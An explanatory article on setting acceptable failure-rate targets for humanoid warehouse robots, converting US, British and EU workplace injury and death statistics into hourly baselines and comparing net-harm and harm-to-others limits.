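# Setting acceptable failure-rate targets for robots against human worker injury rates

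## What a failure-rate target for a robot is

A failure-rate target for a robot is a limit, set in advance, on how often the robot may fail over a given amount of use. Engineers have long worked to such limits in aircraft, railway signalling and the emergency stops of factory machines. The limits are newer and harder to set for learned robots, whose movements come from a model trained on examples or practice instead of a programmer writing out each motion. Nobody can list beforehand everything a learned robot will do, so nobody can guarantee that it will never hurt anyone. A manufacturer, employer or regulator can still decide how often it may do so, and keep it away from people until there is good evidence that it stays within that limit.

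One obvious source for the target is the injury record of the people who do the job now. If warehouse workers get hurt at a known rate per hour, a robot that causes less harm per hour looks like an improvement. Driverless car companies make a similar argument when they compare their cars' crashes per mile with those of human drivers. Whether the argument applies to workplace robots depends on whose injuries are included, how severe they were, and what counts as an hour.

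"Failure rate" can mean how often the robot errs or how often somebody gets hurt, and the two rates can differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

### From a dropped tote to an injury

A humanoid robot, a machine with arms, an upright body and usually two legs, is carrying a tote, the plastic crate that warehouses use to move goods. Its grip slips and the tote falls. This is a failure, because the robot did not do what it should. In an empty aisle, the only result is a cracked crate. But if a worker is crouching at the bottom shelf, below the robot's arms, there is a hazardous situation, meaning that a person is exposed to something that can injure her. She may well have been exposed before the grip slipped. The tote can still miss her or land on a steel toecap, but if it injures her, for example by breaking her wrist, the result is harm.

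For any one kind of failure the chain is a multiplication:

harm rate = failure rate × chance that a person is in the way × chance that the person is then injured

Suppose an operator runs a fleet of 1,000 humanoids that move totes in warehouses, each for 4,000 hours a year, or about eleven hours a day. Together they work 4 million hours a year, as many as 2,000 full-time employees. A fleet of this size is plausible. Chinese factories made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026), and an official expected over 100,000 for the full year.

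In a hypothetical fleet, each robot moves 100 totes an hour and drops one in 10,000. The fleet moves 400 million totes a year, so it drops 40,000. Somebody is in the way of one drop in 50, which makes 800 hazardous situations a year. One in 40 of those ends in an injury, so the fleet injures 20 people a year. Over the fleet's 4 million robot-hours, that is a harm rate of 5 per million robot-hours.

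A buyer can learn almost nothing about injuries from a robot's 99.99% success rate at placing totes alone, because injuries also depend on how often people are in the way. With the same robot and the same 40,000 drops, routing people around the aisles so that someone is in the way only once in 5,000 drops cuts the expected injuries from 20 a year to one every five years.

Drops are one of several sources of harm that have to be added up. Falls, collisions and trapped hands each have their own chain of events, and some harm involves no faulty component. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, the report of a study group at the engineers' association IEEE, point out that risks can arise without any system failure, a problem already familiar from self-driving cars. For example, a robot with every part working to specification might lower its tote exactly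 where its software directed and crush a hand that a shelf upright hid from its cameras. A count of broken parts would miss that injury, so "failure" has to cover whatever the robot should not have done, whether or not something broke.

Some harm from robots involves no event. Prather and Keller warn that humanoids can raise the risk of strain injuries among workers they never touch, by changing the pace and repetition of the work left to people. Anyone setting a target has to specify whether it counts these injuries.

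### Why the fence used to be enough

A traditional industrial robot is an arm on a fixed base that repeats the same path. It stands inside a fence, and opening the gate stops it. In the multiplication above, the fence keeps the chance that a person is in the way close to zero, so the arm can drop parts often with little risk of hurting anyone. Even these robots had a failure-rate target, but it applied to the stop and not to the arm's behaviour. ISO 10218 requires typical high-risk safety functions on industrial robots, the parts of the control system meant to prevent harm, to meet performance level d, the second strictest of five bands for how often such a function may fail dangerously.

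Humanoids have mostly worked behind fences so far. In mid-2026, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint described robots from the American maker Agility working inside a Plexiglas cage at an auto-parts factory. But humanoids are commercially attractive because they can take over jobs in spaces built for people. Mondaq's *4 Risks Supply Chain Leaders Can’t Ignore With Humanoid Robots* describes machines that walk through shared aisles and reach into racks beside people who sometimes behave unpredictably.

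Switching the robot off does not solve the problem either. A fixed arm with its brakes on stays where it is, and machine designers have long treated that as the safe state. A two-legged robot must constantly correct its balance to stay upright, so cutting the power can make it fall. Prather and Keller put the average current humanoid at 163 cm and 66 kg; Mint reports that some models approach 200 pounds (about 90 kg). "It can fall over and crush you," a functional safety engineer told the paper. Prather and Keller conclude that preventing the hazard outright "is not an option" for robots that balance actively. That leaves reducing the risk and evaluating what remains, and that evaluation requires some idea of how much risk is acceptable.

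The makers Mint interviewed are working on different factors of the multiplication. Dexmate lowers the failure rate by putting its robots on heavy wheeled bases so that they do not fall. Neura Robotics says that if its two-legged 4NE1 cannot recover its balance, it will collapse onto itself like a demolished building. This does not reduce the number of falls, but it makes the robot less likely to land on someone. Cobot's machines move at walking pace with a modest grip, so a collision is less likely to injure. These are the companies' own descriptions, and none gave Mint a measured rate.

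Mint calls traditional robots "deterministic" and humanoids "probabilistic". The labels are a bit loose, because a trained model can respond identically to identical input. But its input in a warehouse never repeats exactly, as the light changes, totes vary in weight, and people leave pallets in the aisle. An engineer can check a welding arm by inspecting its program and watching it run its one path. For a humanoid, Prather and Keller describe the space of combinations of task, environment and input as so broad that standardized validation is "at the limits of practicability". Engineers therefore have to infer a failure rate by running the robot under many conditions and counting what goes wrong.

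How much of the robot's control is learned also matters. Prather and Keller sketch a scale from level 0, where the robot is fully pre-programmed, to level 4, where one continuously learning model controls everything. In between are robots in which a trained model only plans the steps. Robots at the upper end, and any whose maker updates their software, change over time, so last year's safety record comes from a slightly different machine.

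Prather and Keller also object to using an hourly rate at all. They write that hazards from instability do not express well as failures per hour, because they depend on what the robot is doing and where, and they prefer success rates for behaviours. Their objection is sound for the engineer who designs the balance controller, but it is weaker against a target for harm, because the two measures can be converted into each other. If a robot is jostled twice an hour and fails to recover once in 100,000 times, it falls 20 times in a million hours. But the conversion holds only for that much jostling. The same robot would have a higher hourly rate in a busier aisle, so an hourly figure means little unless it comes with a description of the workplace.

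### What a complete target contains

A usable failure-rate target is specific enough that a test could show a robot had missed it. "As safe as a human worker" is an aspiration that no test could check in this way. An example of a usable target is fewer than one injury that keeps someone off work for at least a day, among all people on the site, per million robot-hours, demonstrated with 95% confidence. This target has five parts, and changing any of them changes how strict it is.

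A target first specifies the type of harm, because a bruise and a death need different limits. In the example, the harm is a days-away case, an injury serious enough that the worker misses at least a day of work. If the example had instead counted any injury needing more than first aid, the same number would be much harder to meet, because milder injuries would count too.

A target also specifies which people it protects. "All people on the site" includes the technician who repairs the robots and a lorry driver who comes in for a signature. A narrower target might cover only trained staff, who know to keep clear of the machines, and a robot could meet it while regularly injuring visitors.

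A robot's failure rate depends on the unit of exposure, which is easy to overlook. If a humanoid works at half a person's pace, it needs twice as many hours to move the same totes, so at the same hourly injury rate it causes twice as many injuries per tote. Counting charging time as operating hours also lowers the rate without making the robot safer.

A target of one days-away injury per million robot-hours allows the 1,000 robots four such injuries in an average year, and would allow 10,000 robots 40. China's industry ministry and state-assets regulator want deployment capacity on the scale of 10,000 robots, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

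The last part of the target is the confidence level, which is how strong the evidence must be that the true rate is below the limit. Without one, a company can claim success after a single lucky year, because small injury counts vary by chance. A fleet whose true rate is exactly at the limit will have six or more injuries in roughly one year out of five. A fleet with twice that rate will have four or fewer in about one year out of ten, and will appear to meet the target.

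An absence of injuries is even weaker evidence when nobody has counted the hours. The humanoid makers in Mint's report say they are unaware of anyone who has been seriously hurt or killed by one of their robots, but the claim comes without a total of robot-hours or the number of those hours with people within reach. Even a million injury-free hours would rule out only rates above about three per million hours.

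### Standards and regulators in late 2026

The most important standard in development is ISO 25785-1, from the International Organization for Standardization. Its public summary, ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers machines that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, regardless of how many legs, wheels or arms they have. Carole Franklin, who directs standards work at the American trade association A3, told ZDNet Korea (2026) that the title omits "humanoid" because the industry could not easily agree on what a humanoid is, so the committee grouped together all robots that may topple when they lose power.

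The tote-moving fleet would mostly fall within the scope, which covers workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. The scope excludes freezer warehouses and robots whose travel is entirely under an operator's control. The second exclusion matters if a company steers its robots remotely for part of the day and wants to count those hours. ISO is also splitting the work into two parts. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 will cover its use in a particular application. Much of what determines whether a person is in the way of a falling tote, such as aisle layout and staffing, seems to belong in Part 2.

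More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part in the work on Part 1, which formally began in May 2025. Franklin gave May 2028 as the publication date. By mid-2026 the project had reached the committee draft, an early stage. According to ISO (2026), the next stage is a draft international standard, which needs approval from at least 75% of the member bodies voting, followed by a confirmation vote on a final draft. A European version is under way in parallel, according to the entry for *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* in the register of DIN, the German standards body.

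Humanoid robots may be working without cages shortly before the standard is due. In October, Koetsier (2026) wrote in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that this would happen within 18 months, or by around April 2028.

The IEEE study group found large gaps in what standards writers have to build on. Nearly all existing robot standards are written for machines that stay upright without actively balancing. The American R15.08-1 does not exclude legged robots, but its stability checks cover only loads that are too heavy or held too far out. There are no agreed metrics or standard tests for the stability of a balancing robot. The group proposes some, including a test that would record how often a robot falls while carrying a payload, but it acknowledges that nobody has proved that good results on such tests carry over to real work.

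The group's report is inconsistent about how safe a robot needs to be. The bottom line of its market chapter is that "a robot should never harm a human". The stability chapter accepts that a two-legged robot will sometimes fall, as people do, and lists safety targets for robots in shared spaces among the standards still to be written. The chapter on human-robot interaction says that how to define acceptable malfunction rates for different uses "remains an open question". The last two positions are the realistic ones, because engineers cannot design to a rule of zero harm and no amount of testing could show that a robot meets it.

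American regulators are at an earlier stage. On 23 November 2026 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a research agency that does not write binding rules, published a request for information on humanoid robots at work. Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that the request's eight questions include what tests or measures would show how safe the robots are under realistic working conditions, which hazards deserve most attention, and how the robots' benefits and risks compare with those of other robot types. NIOSH will take comments until 22 February 2027. Its earlier *Request for Information about Occupational Robotics Research Prioritization* (2018) concerned robotics research in general. American employers still have the general duty that Mondaq describes, to keep the workplace free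 of serious, recognized hazards. That duty sets no rate of any kind.

China is moving faster, at least in its plans. The August draft that Xinhua reported calls for at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028, including some on testing and safety governance. In December, 周 and 张 (2026) reported in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* that the industry ministry would invite comments on a mandatory ethics standard and eight other mandatory standards, including one each for mechanical and electrical safety. The consultation is about plans to write these standards, so there are no requirements to examine yet.

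No standard or regulator appears to have set a numerical limit on injuries per hour for robots of this kind. The ISO summary contains no such figure, though the full committee draft, which is circulating within the technical committee, may include one. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies of humanoid safety and found that most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls, while fewer addressed standards. Existing limits cover related quantities. Performance levels limit how often a safety function may fail, and the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 limits how hard a collaborative arm may press on a person, so a robot could satisfy both and still injure people more often than the workers it replaced did.

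## Turning workplace injury statistics into an hourly rate

A target for the tote-moving fleet limits injuries per robot-hour, while governments publish injury rates per worker. Converting a published rate to an hourly one takes a single division. Finding out what the published rate includes takes longer and matters more, because the human death rate can vary nearly tenfold depending on which deaths an engineer counts.

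### The conversion

US statistics are the easiest to convert because they are already based on hours worked. US employers must log every work injury or illness that needs more than first aid, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys those logs each year. Its *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026) gives a 2025 rate for private industry of 2.3 recordable cases per 100 full-time equivalents (FTE), of which 0.8 kept the worker off work for at least a day. Counting injuries alone, warehousing and storage had 4.4 cases per 100 FTE, twice the private-industry rate of 2.2.

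An FTE is an amount of work, 2,000 hours, so two half-time packers make one. BLS calculates the rate as follows:

rate per 100 FTE = (cases ÷ hours worked) × 200,000

The 200,000 hours in the published rate represent 100 people working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. Dividing the rate by 200,000 gives cases per hour. For all recordable cases in private industry, 2.3 ÷ 200,000 is 0.0000115 cases per hour, or 11.5 per million hours. The days-away rate of 0.8 becomes 4 per million hours, and the warehousing injury rate becomes 22 per million hours.

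Deaths are counted separately, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026). It lists 5,070 deaths, a rate of 3.3 per 100,000 FTE. Since 100,000 FTE equals 200 million hours of work, the rate is 1.65 deaths per 100 million hours, or about one per 60 million. BLS has not yet published the 2025 count, and in November it had not set a release date.

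BLS reports industry injury rates per 100 FTE, breakdowns by type of accident per 10,000 FTE and deaths per 100,000 FTE. Dividing the death rate by 200,000 hours, an easy mistake because that is the right number for industry injury rates, overstates the risk of death a thousandfold.

Two narrower rates are useful for a warehouse. An earlier release with the same title, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026) of 22 January, breaks down the days-away cases of 2023 and 2024 by event. Contact incidents, in which an object, a machine or another person strikes or squeezes the worker, caused 23.6 days-away cases per 10,000 FTE. The Bureau's *Rate and number of fatal work injuries in selected occupations* gives a 2024 death rate of 5.4 per 100,000 FTE for people who move freight and stock by hand.

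| Harm | People covered | Published rate | Rate per hour | Expected in 4 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordable injury | US warehousing and storage, 2025 | 4.4 per 100 FTE | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 88 |
| Recordable injury or illness | US private industry, 2025 | 2.3 per 100 FTE | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 46 |
| Days-away case | US private industry, 2025 | 0.8 per 100 FTE | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 16 |
| Days-away case from a contact incident | US private industry, 2023–24 | 23.6 per 10,000 FTE | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 |
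| Death | US hand freight and stock movers, 2024 | 5.4 per 100,000 FTE | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.11 (one in 9 years) |
| Death | All US workers, 2024 | 3.3 per 100,000 FTE | 1.65 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.07 (one in 15 years) |

The last column shows how many injuries people would have at these rates if they worked the fleet's 4 million hours a year. The hypothetical fleet's 20 injuries a year can't be compared directly with the 88, because the 20 come from drops alone, while many of the 88 are workers who strained their own backs. The example target of one days-away injury per million robot-hours is a quarter of the private-industry average of 4, but only slightly below the rate for contact incidents, the group most similar to the injuries a robot might cause.

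Comparing injuries per robot per year with injuries per worker per year would make the robots look twice as dangerous as they are, because each robot works as many hours as two full-time workers.

Rounding in the published rate barely changes the result. A published 0.8 could be anything from 0.75 to 0.85, but BLS also gives the illness rate to three digits, which allows a more precise check. That rate and the number of illnesses imply that private-industry employees worked about 214 billion hours in 2025. Dividing the 842,500 days-away cases by those hours gives 3.9 per million hours, compared with 4.0 from the rounded rate.

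### What counts as a case

The 2.3 figure includes illnesses, which a tote-moving robot mostly cannot cause. In 2025 they were under 5% of recordable cases, so the distortion is small. In 2020 they were about a fifth, because employers logged Covid-19 infections as respiratory illnesses. Averaging several years is usually a sensible way to smooth out chance, but in a human baseline averaged over 2020 to 2022, one case in six would be an illness. Covid-19 affected days-away cases for longer, accounting for 5.6 of the 86.6 cases per 10,000 FTE in 2023 and 2024. The injury-only rate, which the table gives for warehousing, avoids the problem.

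Whether an injury counts as a days-away case also depends partly on the employer. If a warehouse gives a packer with a sprained wrist a desk job the next morning, it logs a case of job transfer or restriction, but if it has no desk job to offer, it logs a days-away case. Among American couriers and messengers, transfer and restriction cases rose by 47.5% in 2025, from 20,000 to 29,500, while all other recordable cases fell slightly. BLS does not explain the shift, and the injuries themselves may have changed. But a robot operator could meet a days-away target partly by finding light work for the people its robots hurt. A target that counted both kinds of case would prevent this. In US private industry, the two kinds together came to about 1.4 million cases in 2025, or 6.5 per million hours.

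Days-away cases also vary in severity. In 2023 and 2024 the median case led to 8 days away from work, but the median was 5 days for contact incidents and 13 for falls, slips and trips. Two groups of workers with the same days-away rate may therefore lose very different amounts of working time.

The November release gives only the overall injury rate for warehousing, 4.4. An operator should take the days-away rate from the separate BLS tables that list rates by industry and type of case. Scaling 4.4 down by the national ratio would assume that warehouse injuries keep people off work as often as injuries do nationally.

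### What is inside the death rate

The death rate needs more correction than the injury rates because the census includes every fatal injury at work, whatever the cause. More than a third of the 5,070 deaths in 2024 were transport incidents, mostly on roads. Another 733 were homicides and suicides, and 410 were drug or alcohol overdoses. Using robots to carry totes in place of workers would not have caused or prevented the overdoses.

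*Work Safety Introduction*, from the American non-profit National Safety Council, gives a rate of 2.9 deaths per 100,000 FTE, which already excludes homicides and suicides. The other rates below the first row are estimates, scaled from the headline rate in proportion to the number of deaths that remain.

| Deaths included | Number, 2024 | Per 100,000 FTE | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5,070 | 3.3 | 1.65 × 10⁻⁸ |
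| Without homicides and suicides | 4,337 | 2.9 | 1.45 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Also without overdoses | 3,927 | 2.6 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Also without road, rail, air and water transport | 2,584 | 1.7 | 8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Only people struck by objects, or struck or caught by running machinery | 570 | 0.4 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

The fourth row includes pedestrians killed by vehicles and people killed in vehicles away from public roads, because accidents such as a forklift running someone over happen in warehouses. Some of those pedestrians died on public roads, so the row's rate is still a little too high for a warehouse.

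The last row puts American workers' death rate from objects and machines at about a ninth of the headline rate. These are the deaths a robot is most likely to cause, but the rate is too low to use as the baseline because the 570 deaths are divided by the hours of all workers, including office staff. People who work beside moving machinery must face a higher rate. The right figure for a warehouse aisle probably lies between the last row and the 5.4 for hand freight movers, whose deaths also include road accidents and violence.

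Using the wrong industry category distorts the rate more than any of these causes. The National Safety Council gives 11.1 preventable deaths per 100,000 FTE for transportation and warehousing combined, twice the rate for people who move stock by hand. Lorry drivers account for most of the difference, as the occupation that includes them had 950 deaths and a rate of 25.7. A developer of humanoid robots that used the combined figure as its baseline would be taking credit for avoiding motorway crashes, a risk its robots don't face.

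Rates for narrower groups are also more affected by chance. In 2024, 30 drivers of forklifts and similar vehicles died, a rate of 5.0. Chance alone can move a count that small by about a third in either direction from one year to the next, so a baseline for a single occupation needs several years of death data.

The death and injury series also cover different workers. The census of deaths includes government employees and the self-employed, who accounted for 888 of the deaths in 2024. The injury rates in the first table cover only employees of private firms and leave out farms with fewer than 11 workers. All workers together work about 298 billion hours a year, according to the National Safety Council, compared with roughly 214 billion in the private-industry survey. Dividing an injury rate by the death rate to find injuries per death therefore mixes two workforces.

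### Injuries missing from the logs

All American injury rates start with employers' records. Injured workers may keep quiet for fear of losing shifts, and employers who log many injuries risk higher insurance premiums and more attention from inspectors. Researchers who compare the logs with workers' compensation claims and medical records find cases missing from the logs, but the effect on the national rate is harder to estimate. When the latest figures came out, Gelman (2026), a lawyer who writes about workers' compensation, asked in *Fewer Injuries, Fewer Counters* whether the people and systems behind the falling totals could still be trusted, but he did not estimate how many injuries they miss.

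The National Safety Council's injury estimate is a poor independent check on the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) count because the council derives it from BLS data. The two figures also cover different workers. The council puts medically consulted work injuries in 2024 at 3.95 million, while BLS counted 2.34 million injuries in private industry. The council's figure includes 890,000 injuries to government workers, as well as injuries to people whom the BLS employer survey leaves out.

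Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gets injury counts from employers, who report under a regulation called RIDDOR, and from the Labour Force Survey, which asks workers directly. For 2024/25, HSE lists 59,219 injuries to employees that employers reported and 680,000 people who said they had been injured at work, more than eleven times the employer figure. Much of the gap arises because employers need only report certain serious injuries and those that stop someone doing their normal work for more than seven days, while workers can also mention minor injuries in the survey. The gap therefore sets only a loose upper limit on under-reporting.

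Romania provides clearer evidence of underreporting. Antena 3's *România, pe locul 3 la accidente de muncă mortale în Uniunea Europeană* gives Romania's 2024 rate of non-fatal accidents as 65 per 100,000 workers, the lowest in the European Union, where the average is 1,359. Its death rate is the third highest, at 2.83 per 100,000 against an average of 1.65. If Romania had as many non-fatal accidents per death as the EU as a whole, its non-fatal rate would be about 2,300, and the official count would include roughly one accident in 36. Romania has a different mix of jobs and far deadlier farms, so the true ratio probably differs, but farming seems unlikely to explain a factor of 36.

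Deaths are harder to hide than injuries, and the American census of them is unusually thorough. BLS reviewed more than 25,500 documents for 2024, about five for each death, and multiple documents confirmed the link to work in all but 34 cases. Death counts can still be unreliable elsewhere. Il Sole 24 Ore reports a claim by the Greek organisation OSEETEE that about three quarters of the country's work deaths are missing from official statistics, and says that the EU's statistics office has opened an investigation into the quality of the Greek data.

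Underreported human injuries make a robot target too strict when robot injuries are recorded more fully. If American warehouses log only half their injuries, the real human rate is 44 per million hours, not 22. An operator whose robots carry cameras and force sensors may record nearly every injury they cause, so its fleet would be held to half the real human rate. Doubling the baseline would correct this, but nobody knows that the right multiplier is two, and a company seeking approval for its robots has an incentive to argue for three. If the operator's log also misses half its injuries, doubling the baseline makes its robots look twice as safe as they are.

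It seems better to leave the baseline uncorrected and accept that it is probably somewhat strict. An operator that wants a fairer comparison can count injuries the same way on both sides, for instance by having an outside body ask everyone on the site about injuries for a year before the robots arrive and again afterwards. That would need many sites, because at 22 injuries per million hours, a warehouse with 100 full-time workers has about four a year, far too few to show whether anything changed.

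### Britain and the European Union

In 2025/26, 126 workers died in work-related accidents in Great Britain, or 0.37 per 100,000 workers, according to HSE. The American rate is nine times as high. The gap reflects both real differences in safety and differences in counting, so the British figure is not a straightforward check on the American one.

British figures leave out deaths in traffic on public roads, which the police handle, and suicides. American figures include both, along with overdoses. Taking all transport incidents, violence and overdoses out of the American count leaves about 1.3 deaths per 100,000 FTE, which is still more than three times the British rate. This comparison is rough because it removes American forklift accidents that Britain would count, and because the British rate is per worker, including part-time workers, rather than per FTE. If the average British worker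 works 1,600 hours a year, the British rate is about 2.3 deaths per billion hours, against 6.5 for the reduced American figure.

HSE also avoids comparing the rates directly. Its *Comparisons with other countries* reports ratios between Britain's rate and those of other countries, estimated with models fitted to data from 2012 to 2023. HSE labels these ratios as statistics still in development. A separate HSE technical report, *Comparisons of work-related fatal injuries between Great Britain and other countries*, covers how to harmonise the data country by country. HSE warns readers to treat the results as estimates and not to use them to rank the other countries against each other.

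The EU publishes one set of figures for all its members. Eurostat's *Accidents at work claimed 3 367 lives in the EU in 2024* (2026) gives the number of deaths, and Eunews' *Eurostat* (2026) reports the rate as 1.65 per 100,000 workers. At 2,000 hours per worker, that is about 0.8 deaths per 100 million hours, so the match with the digits of the American hourly rate is a coincidence. According to OSHwiki, an encyclopedia run by the EU's workplace safety agency, the European count includes road accidents during work and any death within a year of the accident. It excludes commuting, deliberate self-injury and accidents with purely medical causes.

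National rates also vary widely around the EU average. France had 3.61 deaths per 100,000 workers, while Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands each had fewer than one. Eurostat calculates a second rate that adjusts for each country's mix of industries, which raises the EU average from 1.65 to 2.10.

The EU counts a non-fatal accident only if the worker is absent for more than three days, yet it reports 1,359 per 100,000 workers. The American days-away rate includes single-day absences but is only 800 per 100,000 FTE. Europe therefore appears to have a higher injury rate than the United States but half the death rate. European workers with better sick pay may stay home longer after the same injury, or American employers may record fewer of their workers' injuries. The two published rates are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

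Britain's survey of workers counts injuries of any severity that people remember when interviewed, so its figures match neither the American logs nor the European four-day rule. FarmingUK's *Agriculture records Britain's highest estimated workplace injury rate* reports HSE's average for the three years to 2025/26 as 1,870 non-fatal injuries per 100,000 workers, and 2,860 in transport and storage.

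An operator should therefore take its baseline from the country where the robots will work, and count the injuries they cause under that country's rules. Death rates differ widely between countries. Over the fleet's 4 million hours a year, the American rate for all workers implies one death every 15 years, while the British rate implies less than one per century.

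## Injuries to the worker and injuries to other people

The human baseline counts injuries that workers suffer, while a robot's target limits injuries that the robot inflicts. Much of the human rate consists of injuries like a warehouse worker's back strain from lifting a tote, which a robot's count would not include because a humanoid that wears out a joint on the same lift only needs a repair. A robot could therefore hurt other people far more often than a human worker does and still come in under the human rate.

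The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 888,220 days-away cases in 2019. Overexertion and awkward movements accounted for 275,590 of them, and falls, slips and trips for another 244,000. Together these made up 58% of the total, and the Bureau's figures for 2023 and 2024 put their share at 53%. Other people sometimes contribute to such injuries, for example by leaving a pallet in the way, but most probably involve only the worker who gets hurt.

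### How many injuries another person causes

The 2019 table has no column for who caused an injury, but for a few kinds of accident it separates the injured worker's own actions from somebody else's. Workers dropped objects on themselves in 12,740 cases, and another person dropped something on them in 2,190. Trolleys and other rolling objects hurt the person pushing them in 5,210 cases and somebody else in 2,140. When a handheld object slipped or swung, the injured worker was holding it in 31,790 cases and another person in 930. Across all three kinds of accident, somebody else was handling the object in about one case in ten.

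The share for all injuries must be lower, because strains rarely involve a second person. Adding up the categories in which another person was involved, or might have been, gives a range:

| What happened to the worker | Cases, 2019 | Share of all days-away cases |
|---|---|---|
| Another person dropped, pushed or held the object that hit the worker | 5,260 | 0.6% |
| A vehicle hit the worker, or two vehicles collided off the road | 13,840 | 1.6% |
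| Another person injured the worker accidentally in some other way | 8,810 | 1.0% |
| *Subtotal: another person probably involved* | *27,910* | *3.1%* |
| An object fell on the worker, with no record that anyone dropped it | 32,790 | 3.7% |
| The worker tripped over an object | 43,020 | 4.8% |
| *Total* | *103,720* | *11.7%* |

The table leaves out 22,330 collisions on public roads, which a tote mover does not risk causing, and 20,870 deliberate injuries. Patients and customers probably inflict many of these injuries, but colleagues inflict some, and replacing those colleagues with robots would remove that risk.

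The estimate of 3% to 12% is weak because it covers all of private industry, and warehouses have more forklifts and falling boxes than offices do. Even the subtotal includes cases with no equivalent in a warehouse. Of the 8,810 other accidental injuries, 4,000 happened while the worker was restraining somebody and 1,440 while moving somebody, such as a nurse lifting a patient.

The categories also describe the last event before the injury, not what led up to it. If a packer trips over a crate that a colleague left in the aisle, the case counts as a trip. An operator should surely count an injury to someone who trips over a tote that a robot left in the aisle, so a fair human figure would have to include trips over things that people left there. Nobody knows how many of the 43,020 cases were trips of this kind.

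Coders also depend on what the employer wrote down. Under the Bureau of Labor Statistics' classification manual (2012), they treat a co-worker's normal actions as accidental unless they have information to the contrary. If a colleague drops a brick on someone, coders classify the case as an object dropped by another person. But if the employer writes only that a brick fell on the worker's foot, the coder cannot know that a colleague was involved. Oregon's claims records also rarely identify the person. In the state's *Accepted disabling claims by accident or exposure event* for 2024, only 8 of 2,519 claims by workers hit by an object list "other person" as the source of the injury. Most of the others list a thing, such as a container, a tool or a vehicle.

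The survey covers only injured employees, so it omits a visitor run over by a forklift driver, for example, and the share understates the harm that workers do to others. The share is also hard to update because the Bureau of Labor Statistics introduced a new classification with the 2023 data, which moved accidental injuries by another person from the violence category to contact incidents. Comparing recent totals for contact incidents with those for 2019 would therefore show an increase that is partly due to the new categories.

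### Two limits from the same statistics

A full comparison counts everyone's injuries with and without the robots:

net harm = injuries the robots cause − the replaced workers' own injuries − injuries those workers would have caused other people

If the result is negative, the robots reduce injuries overall. "Own injuries" here means injuries that involve nobody else. Sorting the human cases by cause prevents double counting. If a worker hits a packer with a trolley, the injury counts only once, as harm the worker did to a colleague.

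At the private-industry rate of 4 days-away cases per million hours, people doing the fleet's 4 million hours of work would have 16 cases a year. If another person causes 5% of them, an illustrative figure from the range above, then 0.8 cases a year are harm to others and 15.2 are the workers' own injuries. This assumes that a robot works at a person's pace. A slower fleet would replace less human work, and both figures would fall in proportion.

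An operator could derive two limits from these numbers. A net-harm limit requires only that total injuries do not rise, so it allows the robots to cause 16 days-away cases a year, or 4 per million robot-hours. A harm-to-others limit requires the robots to hurt other people no more often than the replaced workers did, so it allows only 0.8 cases a year, or 0.2 per million robot-hours. The second limit is 20 times stricter. Using 3% instead of 5% makes it about 33 times stricter, and using 12% makes it about 8 times stricter.

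The hypothetical fleet that injures 20 people a year by dropping totes would cause about 7 days-away cases a year if, as with recordable cases nationally, about a third of those injuries keep someone off work. The workers it replaced suffered 15.2 such cases a year and caused 0.8 among other people, so the fleet reduces the total by 9 cases a year. The operator could truthfully advertise that reduction, but a trade union could also truthfully say that the robots hurt other people almost nine times as often as the replaced workers did.

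The example target of one days-away injury per million robot-hours is four times stricter than the net-harm limit and five times looser than the harm-to-others limit. Anyone who promises a positive risk balance, meaning less harm overall than the human activity the machine replaces, has implicitly chosen the net-harm limit.

The weakest number in the calculation is the 15.2, because it is right only if the replaced workers stop getting hurt. Most of them will presumably take other jobs. If all of them move to jobs with half the injury rate, they will have 8 injuries a year, and the saving shrinks from 9 cases to 1. People also strain themselves loading and servicing the robots.

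### Risk to the people who remain

One objection to the net-harm limit is that some people benefit while others bear the new risk. The replaced workers no longer strain their backs, though they may also have lost their jobs. The people who still work in the aisles can be hurt when robots drop totes on them.

Suppose that 500 full-time workers remain at the fleet's sites after the robots replace 2,000. Before the change, the 2,500 workers had 20 days-away cases a year, so each had a 0.8% chance of one. Afterwards, the remaining 500 have about 4 cases a year of the old kinds and 7 from the robots. The total falls from 20 to 11, but each remaining worker's risk rises to 2.2% a year, nearly three times what it was.

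The objection seems only partly right, but the law supports it in one respect. American employers' general duty concerns their own workplace, so fewer injuries to people who have left is not an obvious defence. The objection also has a moral basis, since the remaining workers did not agree to the extra risk and may get nothing in return.

The objection is also moral, because the remaining workers did not agree to the extra risk and may gain nothing from it.

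Taken strictly, though, the objection would rule out most machines. Before the change, the 2,000 replaced workers caused about 0.8 injuries a year to other people, mostly to one another and only about 0.16 a year to the 500 who stayed. If the robots could not increase the risk to those 500, the whole fleet would be allowed one injury in six years, or 0.04 per million robot-hours.

Warehouses use forklifts even though they kill and injure people on foot as well as drivers. The National Safety Council's *Detailed nonfatal data starting in 2021-2022* attributes 84 work deaths in 2024 to forklifts and similar trucks, along with 15,460 cases involving days away from work over 2023 and 2024. Employers accept forklifts partly because the people who work near them would otherwise have to lift the pallets themselves. With a humanoid fleet, much of the benefit goes to workers who are no longer on site.

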